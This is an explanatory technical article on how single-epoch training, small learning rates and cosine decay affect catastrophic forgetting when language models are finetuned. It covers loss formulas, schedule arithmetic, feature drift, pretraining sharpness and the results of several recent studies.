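# Single-epoch training, small learning rates and cosine decay as ways to limit forgetting in finetuning

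## Finetuning, epochs, learning rates and forgetting

Finetuning trains an existing neural network further on new data, usually far less than it was first trained on. It is the standard way to fit a general language model to a particular job, called the target task, such as answering a company's support tickets or picking the right software tool for a request. Finetuning usually improves performance on the target task but often damages other abilities, a loss researchers call forgetting. The model may follow instructions less exactly, write worse code or refuse fewer harmful requests. Some remedies change the data or freeze most of the network. The simplest change only the training settings: how many times the run passes over the data, how large each change to the network is, and how that size shrinks during the run.

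*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes the stages of training a language model goes through before it reaches users. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so that it learns to behave as an assistant. Reinforcement learning often follows. Here, an aligned model is one that has already learned to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. This section is about what happens when somebody runs SFT again on an aligned model with a narrow dataset.

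### The loss and the update step

SFT needs a number that says how badly the model currently predicts the example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$, that number is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

in the notation of Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, so surprising tokens dominate. Nothing in this formula refers to any other task. Whatever happens to the model's other abilities is a side effect.

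The validation loss is the same quantity averaged over target-task responses kept out of training. It shows whether the model has learned something that carries over to new examples of the target task.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At step $i$ the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient $g_i$ of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

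$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta_i \, g_i$$

The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. This is plain stochastic gradient descent. Most finetuning runs use a variant called AdamW, which also rescales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's past gradients, but the learning rate still multiplies every step.

Whether a learning rate is small depends on the finetuning method. Joshi and colleagues fully finetuned a model with 7 billion weights, allowing every weight to change, at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, works best at much higher rates.

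### Epochs, batches and step counts

An epoch is one full pass over the finetuning data. With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and batch size $B$, the number of update steps is

$$T = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran most of their experiments on 5,000 examples for one epoch, and 16 was among the batch sizes they tried. At that batch size, one epoch takes 313 steps, with the last batch half full, and eight epochs would take about 2,500.

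For a fixed number of epochs, batch size changes the number of steps but not how often the model sees each example. One of the datasets that Joshi and colleagues used has 2,674 chemistry questions. Two epochs over it take about 334 steps at batch size 16 and about 84 at batch size 64. The number of epochs alone therefore doesn't determine how much training took place. The number of steps doesn't either, since 334 steps at batch size 16 could be two passes over this dataset or a single pass over one twice as large, with no example repeated.

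### Cosine decay

The learning rate need not stay the same throughout a run. The rule by which it changes is the schedule, and Rofin and colleagues describe the cosine schedule as the typical one for SFT. The formula comes from Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, who were training image classifiers:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

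The rate starts at its peak $\eta_{\max}$, falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end, and reaches $\eta_{\min}$ at step $T$. Loshchilov and Hutter then abruptly raised the rate again and repeated the decay several times. Finetuning runs normally use a single decay, with $\eta_{\min}$ at or near zero. Because the rate changes at every batch rather than once per epoch, even a one-epoch run gets a complete decay.

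With $\eta_{\min} = 0$, the learning rates over the whole run have a simple sum. The cosine at step $t$ cancels the cosine at step $T - t$, which leaves only the first step unpaired, and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\,(T + 1)$$

When cosine decay takes the learning rate from its peak to near zero, the sum of the learning rates over all steps is about half the peak times the number of steps. This sum is a rough guide to how far training can move the weights from their starting values, and large movements tend to disturb what the weights already encode. The actual distance also depends on the size of the gradients and on whether successive steps point in the same direction.

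The schedule depends on the planned length $T$, and this creates a trap when people compare numbers of epochs. Suppose one run has a planned length of one epoch, and another has a planned length of eight but somebody stops it after the first. Both have passed over the same 5,000 examples once. In the stopped run, though, the cosine has barely begun to fall. Its average over the first eighth of the schedule is

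$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sin(\pi/8)}{\pi/8}\right) \approx 0.987$$

or about 99% of the peak. The table works this through for batch size 16, with a constant rate for comparison.

| Run | Steps taken | Average rate, share of peak | Rate at the end, share of peak | Sum of rates, in multiples of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch with its own cosine decay | 313 | 50% | near 0 | 157 |
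| Eight-epoch cosine run, stopped after one | 313 | 99% | 96% | 309 |
| One epoch at a constant rate | 313 | 100% | 100% | 313 |
| Eight epochs of cosine decay, completed | 2,500 | 50% | near 0 | 1,250 |

The stopped run is almost a constant-rate run. Its sum of learning rates is nearly twice that of the true one-epoch run, and it skips the final stretch of tiny steps. A checkpoint saved after the first epoch of a long run is therefore poor evidence of what a planned one-epoch run would do. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of epochs by training separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with its own full schedule.

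*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as linear warmup followed by cosine decay. The rate climbs from near zero to its peak over the first few percent of the steps, then falls. Linear warmup averages half the peak rate, as cosine decay does, so adding it hardly changes the total for a completed run. It does lower the average for the run stopped after one epoch, from 99% of the peak to about 87% if warmup takes 3% of the planned 2,500 steps, and to about 60% if it takes 10%. In both cases, the rate at the stopping point is close to its peak.

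### What counts as forgetting

The term "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to 1989 work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within five trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%, and by 15 trials it could not answer any of them.

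Finetuned language models seldom lose everything like this, so studies need a measure of degree. In what follows, forgetting is the drop in general capabilities from just before finetuning to just after it, where general capabilities are abilities outside the target task that the model already had:

$$\text{forgetting} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{before}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{after})$$

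$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is the average accuracy on a set of tests unrelated to the finetuning data. Retention is the degree to which the model keeps the abilities these tests measure. Joshi and colleagues use this definition with nine categories of test, including code, mathematics and common sense. Two categories test whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), so becoming less safe also counts as forgetting.

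Prashant and colleagues define forgetting as the rise in the model's average loss on its old tasks. Loss is more convenient for theory than accuracy because one can compute its change at each step, and these changes add up exactly to the total, but accuracy is closer to what a user would notice.

The choice of tests matters a great deal, and two of the most common ones show why.

- **IFEval** tests whether a model's written answers obey instructions that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or putting the whole answer in JSON (a structured data format), spread over 541 prompts. The model has to produce a full answer, and the checking program looks only at whether the answer obeys the instructions, not at whether it is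 any good otherwise.
- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The model does not have to write anything. In the standard procedure the prompt ends with "Answer:", and whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice.

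Finetuning can sharply lower a model's IFEval accuracy while barely changing its MMLU accuracy, so testing only MMLU can miss forgetting. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model, on questions from the American bar exam. In the SFT run they selected as the best compromise between learning and retention, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.3% to 50.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.6%. The average over all nine categories fell by 9.9 points.

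An average can also hide a large drop on one benchmark. In the corresponding run on chemistry questions, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the IFEval score fell by 9 points, which was partly offset by a gain of almost 6 points on code. The separate scores are worth checking wherever a study gives them.

IFEval accuracy can be strict or loose, and it can be counted by whole prompt or by single instruction. The loose version forgives things like stray formatting marks or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, the same answers scored 76.9% on strict accuracy by prompt and 85.4% on loose accuracy by instruction. O'Neill and colleagues report the first measure, and Joshi and colleagues report the second. A before-and-after difference within one study is meaningful, but comparing the scores or the sizes of the drops across these two studies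 is risky.

A lower score also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. French describes early experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found that this is not true of all forgetting. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether language models lose the knowledge or only have trouble retrieving it. To distinguish the two, they suggest testing the same ability with both a written and a multiple-choice test.

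### The rule under examination

The following sections examine the rule of finetuning for one epoch with a small learning rate that decays along a cosine to near zero. People often adopt these three settings together, but each could help or fail to help without the others. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) treats them as separate factors in image classifiers that learn a series of tasks. The smallest initial rate, the fewest epochs and a continuously decaying schedule each generally gave the least forgetting, but that schedule also gave the lowest accuracy of the three schedules tested. Experiments on language models are needed to tell whether they behave the same way.

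Low forgetting is easy to get on its own. A learning rate of zero causes none, and teaches nothing. So each claim is interesting only if the model still learns the target task reasonably well:

- **Epochs.** With the same data, peak rate and type of schedule, one pass causes less forgetting than several. Going from one epoch to eight multiplies the update steps by eight and also repeats every example. To tell these effects apart, one can compare eight passes over 5,000 examples with a single pass over 40,000 different ones, which takes the same 2,500 steps.
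- **Learning rate.** With the same data, number of epochs and schedule, a lower peak causes less forgetting. The open issue is whether it does so only because the model learns less of the target task, or whether it forgets less even when it has learned just as much.
- **Cosine decay.** With the same data, number of epochs and peak rate, letting the rate fall to near zero causes less forgetting than holding it constant. Cosine decay also halves the sum of the learning rates, so a fairer test of the schedule's shape would include a constant-rate run at half the peak.

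## Why large updates cause more forgetting

Large steps cause more forgetting than small ones even when both bring the model to the same loss on the finetuning data, so learning less is not the only reason a lower learning rate reduces forgetting. Large steps seem to do more damage because they change the model's internal features more for the same amount of learning, and because they let random noise in training push the weights further. How much a given change harms the model also depends on its pretraining.

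### Distance and curvature

A rough formula connects forgetting to the movement of the weights. Take the pretraining loss, meaning the model's average loss on the kind of general text it first learned from, as a stand-in for its general capabilities. Finetuning changes the weights $\theta$ by some vector $\Delta$. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the resulting change in pretraining loss with a second-order Taylor expansion:

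$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. After long pretraining the gradient is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. What remains is

$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of $\Delta$, or how quickly the loss bends upward as the weights move that way. Going twice as far in the same direction causes four times the forgetting, while a long move in a flat direction may cost almost nothing.

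Watts and colleagues checked this estimate on language models with 60 million weights, which they finetuned on computer code. The estimate was close to the measured forgetting at small learning rates. At larger rates it was usually too high, and the error grew with the rate, so the square law overstates the forgetting caused by large updates.

The formula does not give the distance the weights have to move to learn a task. If every run that reached a given loss had moved the weights the same distance in the same direction, the learning rate would not affect forgetting.

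### Feature drift at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues finetuned four base models with about 1 billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Each run used a constant learning rate after 20 warmup steps, so the schedule can't explain the results. Throughout each run, they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense.

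All the runs lost some general ability. At any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates scored lower on the general tests. This counts against the idea that a model forgets only because it has too few weights to hold both the old material and the new. If that were the only cause, runs that fit the new data equally well should forget equally.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the runs on training loss limits the comparison, because two models with equal training loss can perform differently on new examples of the target task. Their experiment shows that the learning rate affects which solution training finds, but not which rate best balances learning and retention.

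To see what had changed inside the models, they measured feature drift. In a transformer, each token has a vector of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Rofin and colleagues collected these vectors at a given layer, before and after finetuning, and found the $k$ directions along which they vary most. Those directions are a rough description of the main features the layer uses. The mean principal angle measures how far finetuning has rotated them:

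$$\mathrm{MPA}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\right)$$

The rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ are the $k$ main directions in the base model and the finetuned model, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product of the two matrices. With $k=1$, the measure is the angle between two directions. It is 0 for identical models and reaches $\pi/2$, a right angle, when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other. On Gemma 3, the measure correlated almost perfectly with one based on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features.

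At equal training loss, the models finetuned at higher learning rates had rotated further from the base model. Most of this gap appeared early in finetuning.

### Why a large step is inefficient

Rofin and colleagues also evaluated OLMo 1 within each of its first 100 updates, at several points on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. On average, the angle grew about linearly along the line, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The second half of a large step therefore adds about as much drift as the first half but reduces the loss less.

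A simple quadratic loss shows how big this effect can be. Suppose the gradient has length $g$ and the finetuning loss has curvature $\lambda$ in the gradient's direction. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights a distance $\eta g$ and lowers the loss by $\eta g^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\lambda g^2$. If drift is proportional to distance, the drift per unit of loss reduction is proportional to

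$$\frac{\eta g}{\eta g^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\lambda g^2}=\frac{1}{g\,(1-\eta\lambda/2)}$$

The drift per unit of loss reduction is $1.14/g$ when $\eta\lambda$ is 0.25, $2/g$ when it is 1, and $4/g$ when it is 1.5. At $\eta\lambda=2$, the step overshoots the minimum so far that the model drifts without the loss falling at all. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less drift than a few large ones, if the drift from successive steps mostly adds up.

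The learning rate and the curvature appear in the last factor only as a product. On this account, raising the curvature has the same effect as raising the learning rate, which matters when comparing different starting models.

Prashant and colleagues also link forgetting to step size. They give an upper bound on the forgetting at each step, and the bound's leading term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss.

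### A toy model with many solutions

Rofin and colleagues built a toy model that shows why two models can fit the same data equally well yet retain different things. The toy model is a regression with 100 possible features, in which the weight on each feature is the product of two trainable numbers. The pretrained model starts with features 23 to 66, and the finetuning task needs features 0 to 45. Features 46 to 66 are therefore useless for the new task, but losing them counts as forgetting.

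Rofin and colleagues' experiment had fewer training examples than features, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, but only some of them keep features 46 to 66. When trained with small steps, the model fit the task and stayed close to its pretrained features. With large steps, it also reached near-zero training loss, but it lost much of what it had learned about features 46 to 66.

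Every perfect solution has the same loss, so the training settings determine which one the model reaches. Researchers call this implicit regularization. A language model finetuned on a few thousand examples is in a similar position, because it has far more weights than the data can constrain. The toy model shows that the mechanism can work, and the experiments on the four 1-billion-weight models show the same pattern in real language models. Neither proves that the mechanism accounts for most of the forgetting in practice.

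### Fast suppression and slow loss

Each batch contains only a few examples, so part of every update is noise. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise causes a separate, slower kind of forgetting. In its account, finetuning first stops the model from showing an ability and only much later destroys the internal representations behind it.

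They studied this mainly in an artificial language, where they knew exactly which rules the model had learned. Every sequence starts from a single symbol. The grammar replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. In their main setting, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six interchangeable pairs, which allows about 11 trillion valid sequences. No two symbols share a pair, so every sequence can be parsed in only one way.

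Luo and colleagues pretrained a small transformer (12.6 million weights) on this language for a million steps. For finetuning, they deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol. The finetuning data never used the deleted pairs, just as a set of English support tickets contains no French, and the training loss had no special penalty for them.

They tracked two things:

- **Behaviour.** How often do the model's own sequences use deleted rules? Before finetuning the share is one half.
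- **Representations.** If someone rewrites part of the input with a deleted pair that means the same thing, does the model's internal vector stay the same? In the pretrained model it does, because the model has learned that the pairs are interchangeable.

The model quickly stopped producing the deleted rules, but its representations stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, it could still predict the right continuation when the rules appeared in its input.

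### How the two kinds of forgetting depend on the learning rate

Luo and colleagues repeated the finetuning at learning rates ($\eta$) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour was proportional to $1/\eta$, while the number needed to lose the representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Lowering the rate tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.00003, made suppression take ten times as many steps and representational loss a hundred times as many.

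The explanation is that Adam, the optimizer they used, moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step, however large or small its gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the moves add up and after $t$ steps the weight has travelled about $\eta t$. If the moves are random, many of them cancel, and the typical distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To travel a distance $D$ therefore takes

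$$t_{\text{signal}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta}\qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps. The first matches the suppression of behaviour and the second matches the loss of representations. The distance of all the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$ late in training, as a random walk would.

Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps keeps $\eta t$ the same, so the behaviour changes just as much. But $\eta^2 t$ falls to $\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2=\tfrac{1}{2}$ of its original value, so the run gets only half as far towards losing the representations.

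| Learning rate | Steps | Behavioural change ($\eta t$) | Progress towards representational loss ($\eta^2 t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

(All values are relative to the first row.)

Using smaller batches to get the extra steps makes each gradient noisier. The result may not apply if the extra steps come from more epochs, because Luo and colleagues drew new sequences for every batch.

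They also tested whether noise was responsible. In one experiment they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down the probability of tokens the model already rated very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, as expected, but the representations decayed exactly as before. So continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the decay.

In another experiment, pulling every weight slightly back towards its pretrained value at each step left the suppression unchanged, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Strong ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made the model lose the representations sooner. Weight decay acts over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda_{\text{wd}})$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$ is the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient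 of 0.1, that is a million steps, so weight decay at that setting should make little difference in a finetuning run of a few hundred steps.

### Recovering a suppressed ability

If the representations survive, the ability may be recoverable. Luo and colleagues tested this by retraining the finetuned models on the full grammar. Models that had suppressed the deleted rules but kept the representations relearned most levels of the grammar much faster than a new model learned them. The exception was the simplest, bottom-level rules, which a new model learns almost immediately. Most of the speed advantage disappeared once the representations had decayed.

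Longer finetuning made recovery slower even while the representations were intact, because the model assigned lower and lower probability to the deleted rules. Prompting alone did not restore the behaviour. When Luo and colleagues prompted the model with the first half of a sequence that used deleted rules, it processed that half correctly but generated the second half almost entirely with the rules it had kept.

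They found a similar pattern in natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then finetuned it on English only. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about step 100. When bilingual training resumed from the step 100 checkpoint, the model recovered its French almost immediately. When it resumed from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only seen English. The same thing happened with English and Turkish.

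In this small model, lasting damage set in after a few hundred steps, about the length of many one-epoch finetuning runs. That number may differ for a larger model, a different learning rate or a less drastic change in the data. The evidence for the $1/\eta$ and $1/\eta^2$ laws is also narrower than the evidence for the split between fast and slow forgetting. Luo and colleagues tested the laws only in the artificial grammar, but they saw a similar split "in limited cases" in existing code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, finetuned to use a single formatting style.

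The main experiments are also limited because finetuning narrowed what the model produced and taught it nothing new. A target task usually requires the model to learn something new, and then the gradient itself may displace old features, even without noise. In the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, differences in drift between learning rates appeared near the start of finetuning, which fits a direct effect of the steps better than a slow accumulation of noise. Both mechanisms could be at work, perhaps at different points in a run, and both favour more, smaller steps.

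If forgetting early in finetuning is mostly suppression, brief further training on general data might reverse it. Without that training, the deployed model still lacks the forgotten ability.

### Why some starting models forget more

Forgetting also depends on the curvature $\kappa$ in the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\kappa$. If two models move equally far, the one in the more sharply curved region forgets more. The curvature is mostly fixed before finetuning begins.

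The first sign of this in language models came from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They finetuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. More pretraining always improved the base model. But after finetuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. They used the term catastrophic overtraining for this effect, in which pretraining beyond some point makes the finetuned model worse. They did not see it in OLMo-7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so pretraining on that many tokens does not always cause it.

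These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. They then finetuned these models at fixed learning rates or added random noise to the weights. The same learning rate or amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained on more tokens. As pretraining grew longer, the base model at first improved faster than its sensitivity grew, but eventually its sensitivity grew faster. With higher finetuning rates, this happened after fewer pretraining tokens.

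They also proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer linear network. Such a network learns its features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and every feature it has learned is one more thing that noise can disturb. If the features have strengths $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots$, the network has $d$ inputs and the noise has standard deviation $\gamma$, then learning feature $n$ makes the network worse after the noise whenever

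$$\sigma_n<2d\gamma^2$$

Late in pretraining the remaining features are weak. They add little to the model, and the risk of disturbing them outweighs the gain.

### How pretraining schedules change sharpness

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. It is usually defined as the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The learning rate limits sharpness. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the weights diverge. Training at rate $\eta$ therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above $2/\eta$. Rofin and colleagues explain that, in practice, sharpness tends to climb until it hovers around this limit. When the rate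 decays to a tenth of its peak, the limit becomes ten times higher and the model can move into much sharper regions.

This theory covers plain gradient descent. Language models are trained with noisy batches and adaptive optimizers, and nobody has proved that this kind of training follows the same rule, so the evidence has to come from measurements. Computing the largest eigenvalue takes too much computation for a large model. Rofin and colleagues instead added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They had first checked on a 14-million-weight model that this measure tracks true sharpness.

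Rofin and colleagues applied this to the published pretraining checkpoints of five language models. The clearest cases were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, with decay only at the end. Sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. When they finetuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps at a fixed rate, forgetting and feature drift jumped at the point where sharpness began to rise. In OLMo, finetuning later, sharper checkpoints at a fixed rate had much the same effect as finetuning an earlier checkpoint at a higher rate, as the product $\eta\lambda$ suggests.

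They conclude that learning-rate decay, more than the number of tokens, drives catastrophic overtraining, but the evidence is mixed. They tried to confirm this by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with a decay to zero after step 1,000. Sharpness was about the same in both runs and even fell slightly, which did not support their explanation. The run may have been too short, or the switch to a different dataset may have disturbed it. The small models of Springer and colleagues also fit this explanation poorly, since all of them ended at a rate of zero and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer cosine run spends more steps at low rates, so that result doesn't rule the explanation out.

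Training models from scratch under different schedules gives stronger evidence. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, using learning rates that either decayed or stayed constant after warmup. They then finetuned each model on a general instruction dataset, searching for the best finetuning rate for each. The constant-rate 8-billion-weight model scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay before finetuning and 1.1 points above it afterward. For the smaller models, the gap went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 above.

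The models with decay were also two to three times sharper, as measured by the sum of the curvature over all directions. Among the 1-billion-weight models, sharper ones did worse after finetuning, with a correlation of −0.71, though there were only a few models. Yano and colleagues did not measure forgetting directly, because they used different tests before and after finetuning. The constant-rate models may therefore have learned more, lost less, or both.

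Watts and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss. They pretrained more than 80 models with 20 to 150 million weights and ran over 3,500 finetuning experiments on them. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining led to less forgetting for the same finetuning loss, even when they made the base model slightly worse. Shorter decay phases also helped. Decaying over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off between finetuning loss and forgetting. In an earlier workshop version of the study, they also found that a constant rate with a short final decay beat a cosine schedule in pretraining.

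Watts and colleagues then reduced sharpness with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from weights where a small change would raise the loss a lot, but takes about twice the compute per step. A 60-million-weight model pretrained with SAM forgot 80% less than one pretrained without it when both were finetuned on code to the same finetuning loss. Watts and colleagues also used SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens of training a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. Its average benchmark score before finetuning was 42.9, against 43.2 without SAM, and it forgot 31% less when finetuned on mathematics problems. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the model was finetuned on a music dataset.

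A high learning rate is thus useful in pretraining, because it keeps the model in a flat region, but harmful in finetuning, because it lets the model move too far.

Most people who finetune a model cannot redo its pretraining, but they can adjust the learning rate to suit it. A rate that was safe for one model may be too high for another of the same size with longer pretraining or a longer decay. If drift depends on $\eta\lambda$ as in the quadratic example, a model that is two to three times sharper needs a rate two to three times lower for the same drift per unit of learning. This is an extrapolation, particularly for aligned models, because all these studies finetuned base models and none measured sharpness after alignment training.

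Lowering the learning rate can also hurt performance on the target task. Springer and colleagues found that whether overtraining hurts depends on how the best rate for the target task changes as pretraining gets longer. If that rate falls quickly, the finetuned model can improve both at the target task and in its general abilities. If it falls slowly or not at all, using a lower rate protects the general abilities but makes the model worse at the target task.

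## How the number of epochs affects forgetting

Studies of how epochs affect forgetting can seem to disagree simply because some fix the dataset and others fix the number of update steps. Training for more epochs on the same dataset takes more steps, which often makes a model forget more. When the number of steps is fixed, more epochs mean fewer distinct examples, and there is much less evidence that this increases forgetting. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, even found that it reduced forgetting on MMLU.

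### More epochs on the same data

O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, a company that sells tools for training and running AI models. They used data from four customer tasks, called support, leasing, security and docs, and built an automatic evaluation for each task with the customer. A model then drafted each training response, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. The examples in each dataset are therefore unusually consistent, so contradictory training data is unlikely to explain the forgetting.

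In the epoch experiments, they finetuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with full finetuning and with LoRA, and also a 1.7B Qwen model. Each run used 5,000 examples. They call the starting models base models, but they report 78% accuracy on IFEval for the 8B size before finetuning, which suggests that the model had already had instruction training.

O'Neill and colleagues used learning rates of about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full finetuning because these gave the lowest validation loss after one epoch. They didn't consider forgetting when choosing them. Extra epochs might cause less forgetting at lower rates.

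For both 8B models, the validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through epoch eight, on every dataset and with both finetuning methods. On the harder tasks, it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum. The 1.7B model overfitted even more.

IFEval accuracy fell with more epochs in about half the cases, most steeply on tasks that involve many instructions. Full finetuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data reduced accuracy from 78% to 73% after two epochs and to 34% after eight. LoRA reduced accuracy about as much as full finetuning did.

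O'Neill and colleagues write that "most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning at all", and that later epochs only deepen it. The support example doesn't fit this description, because the model lost 5 points in the first two epochs and 39 in the next six.

The description may fit the extraction tasks better, where IFEval accuracy was low but hardly changed with the number of epochs. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to a low starting score. But the untuned model's IFEval score is the same whichever task it is then finetuned on, so most of the drop probably happened during the first epoch. If so, a one-epoch limit would have prevented most of the forgetting on the support task but very little on the extraction tasks.

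They also tested each finetuned model on the other three customer tasks. After the longest runs, the average score on each of those tasks was 0.05 to 0.44 lower than the untuned model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They give this comparison only for the longest runs, so it is unclear how much of the loss a single epoch would have caused.

### Adding new examples instead of repeating old ones

O'Neill and colleagues ran a follow-up to separate the effect of repeating examples from the effect of taking more steps. They trained the two 8B models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for 1, 2 and 4 epochs, using every dataset except support.

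One epoch over 10,000 examples takes as many steps as two epochs over 5,000. In all 12 comparisons of this kind, the run with more distinct examples had a lower validation loss, by 16% on average, so repetition contributes to overfitting and not just the number of steps. Even at the two larger dataset sizes, four epochs always gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two epochs.

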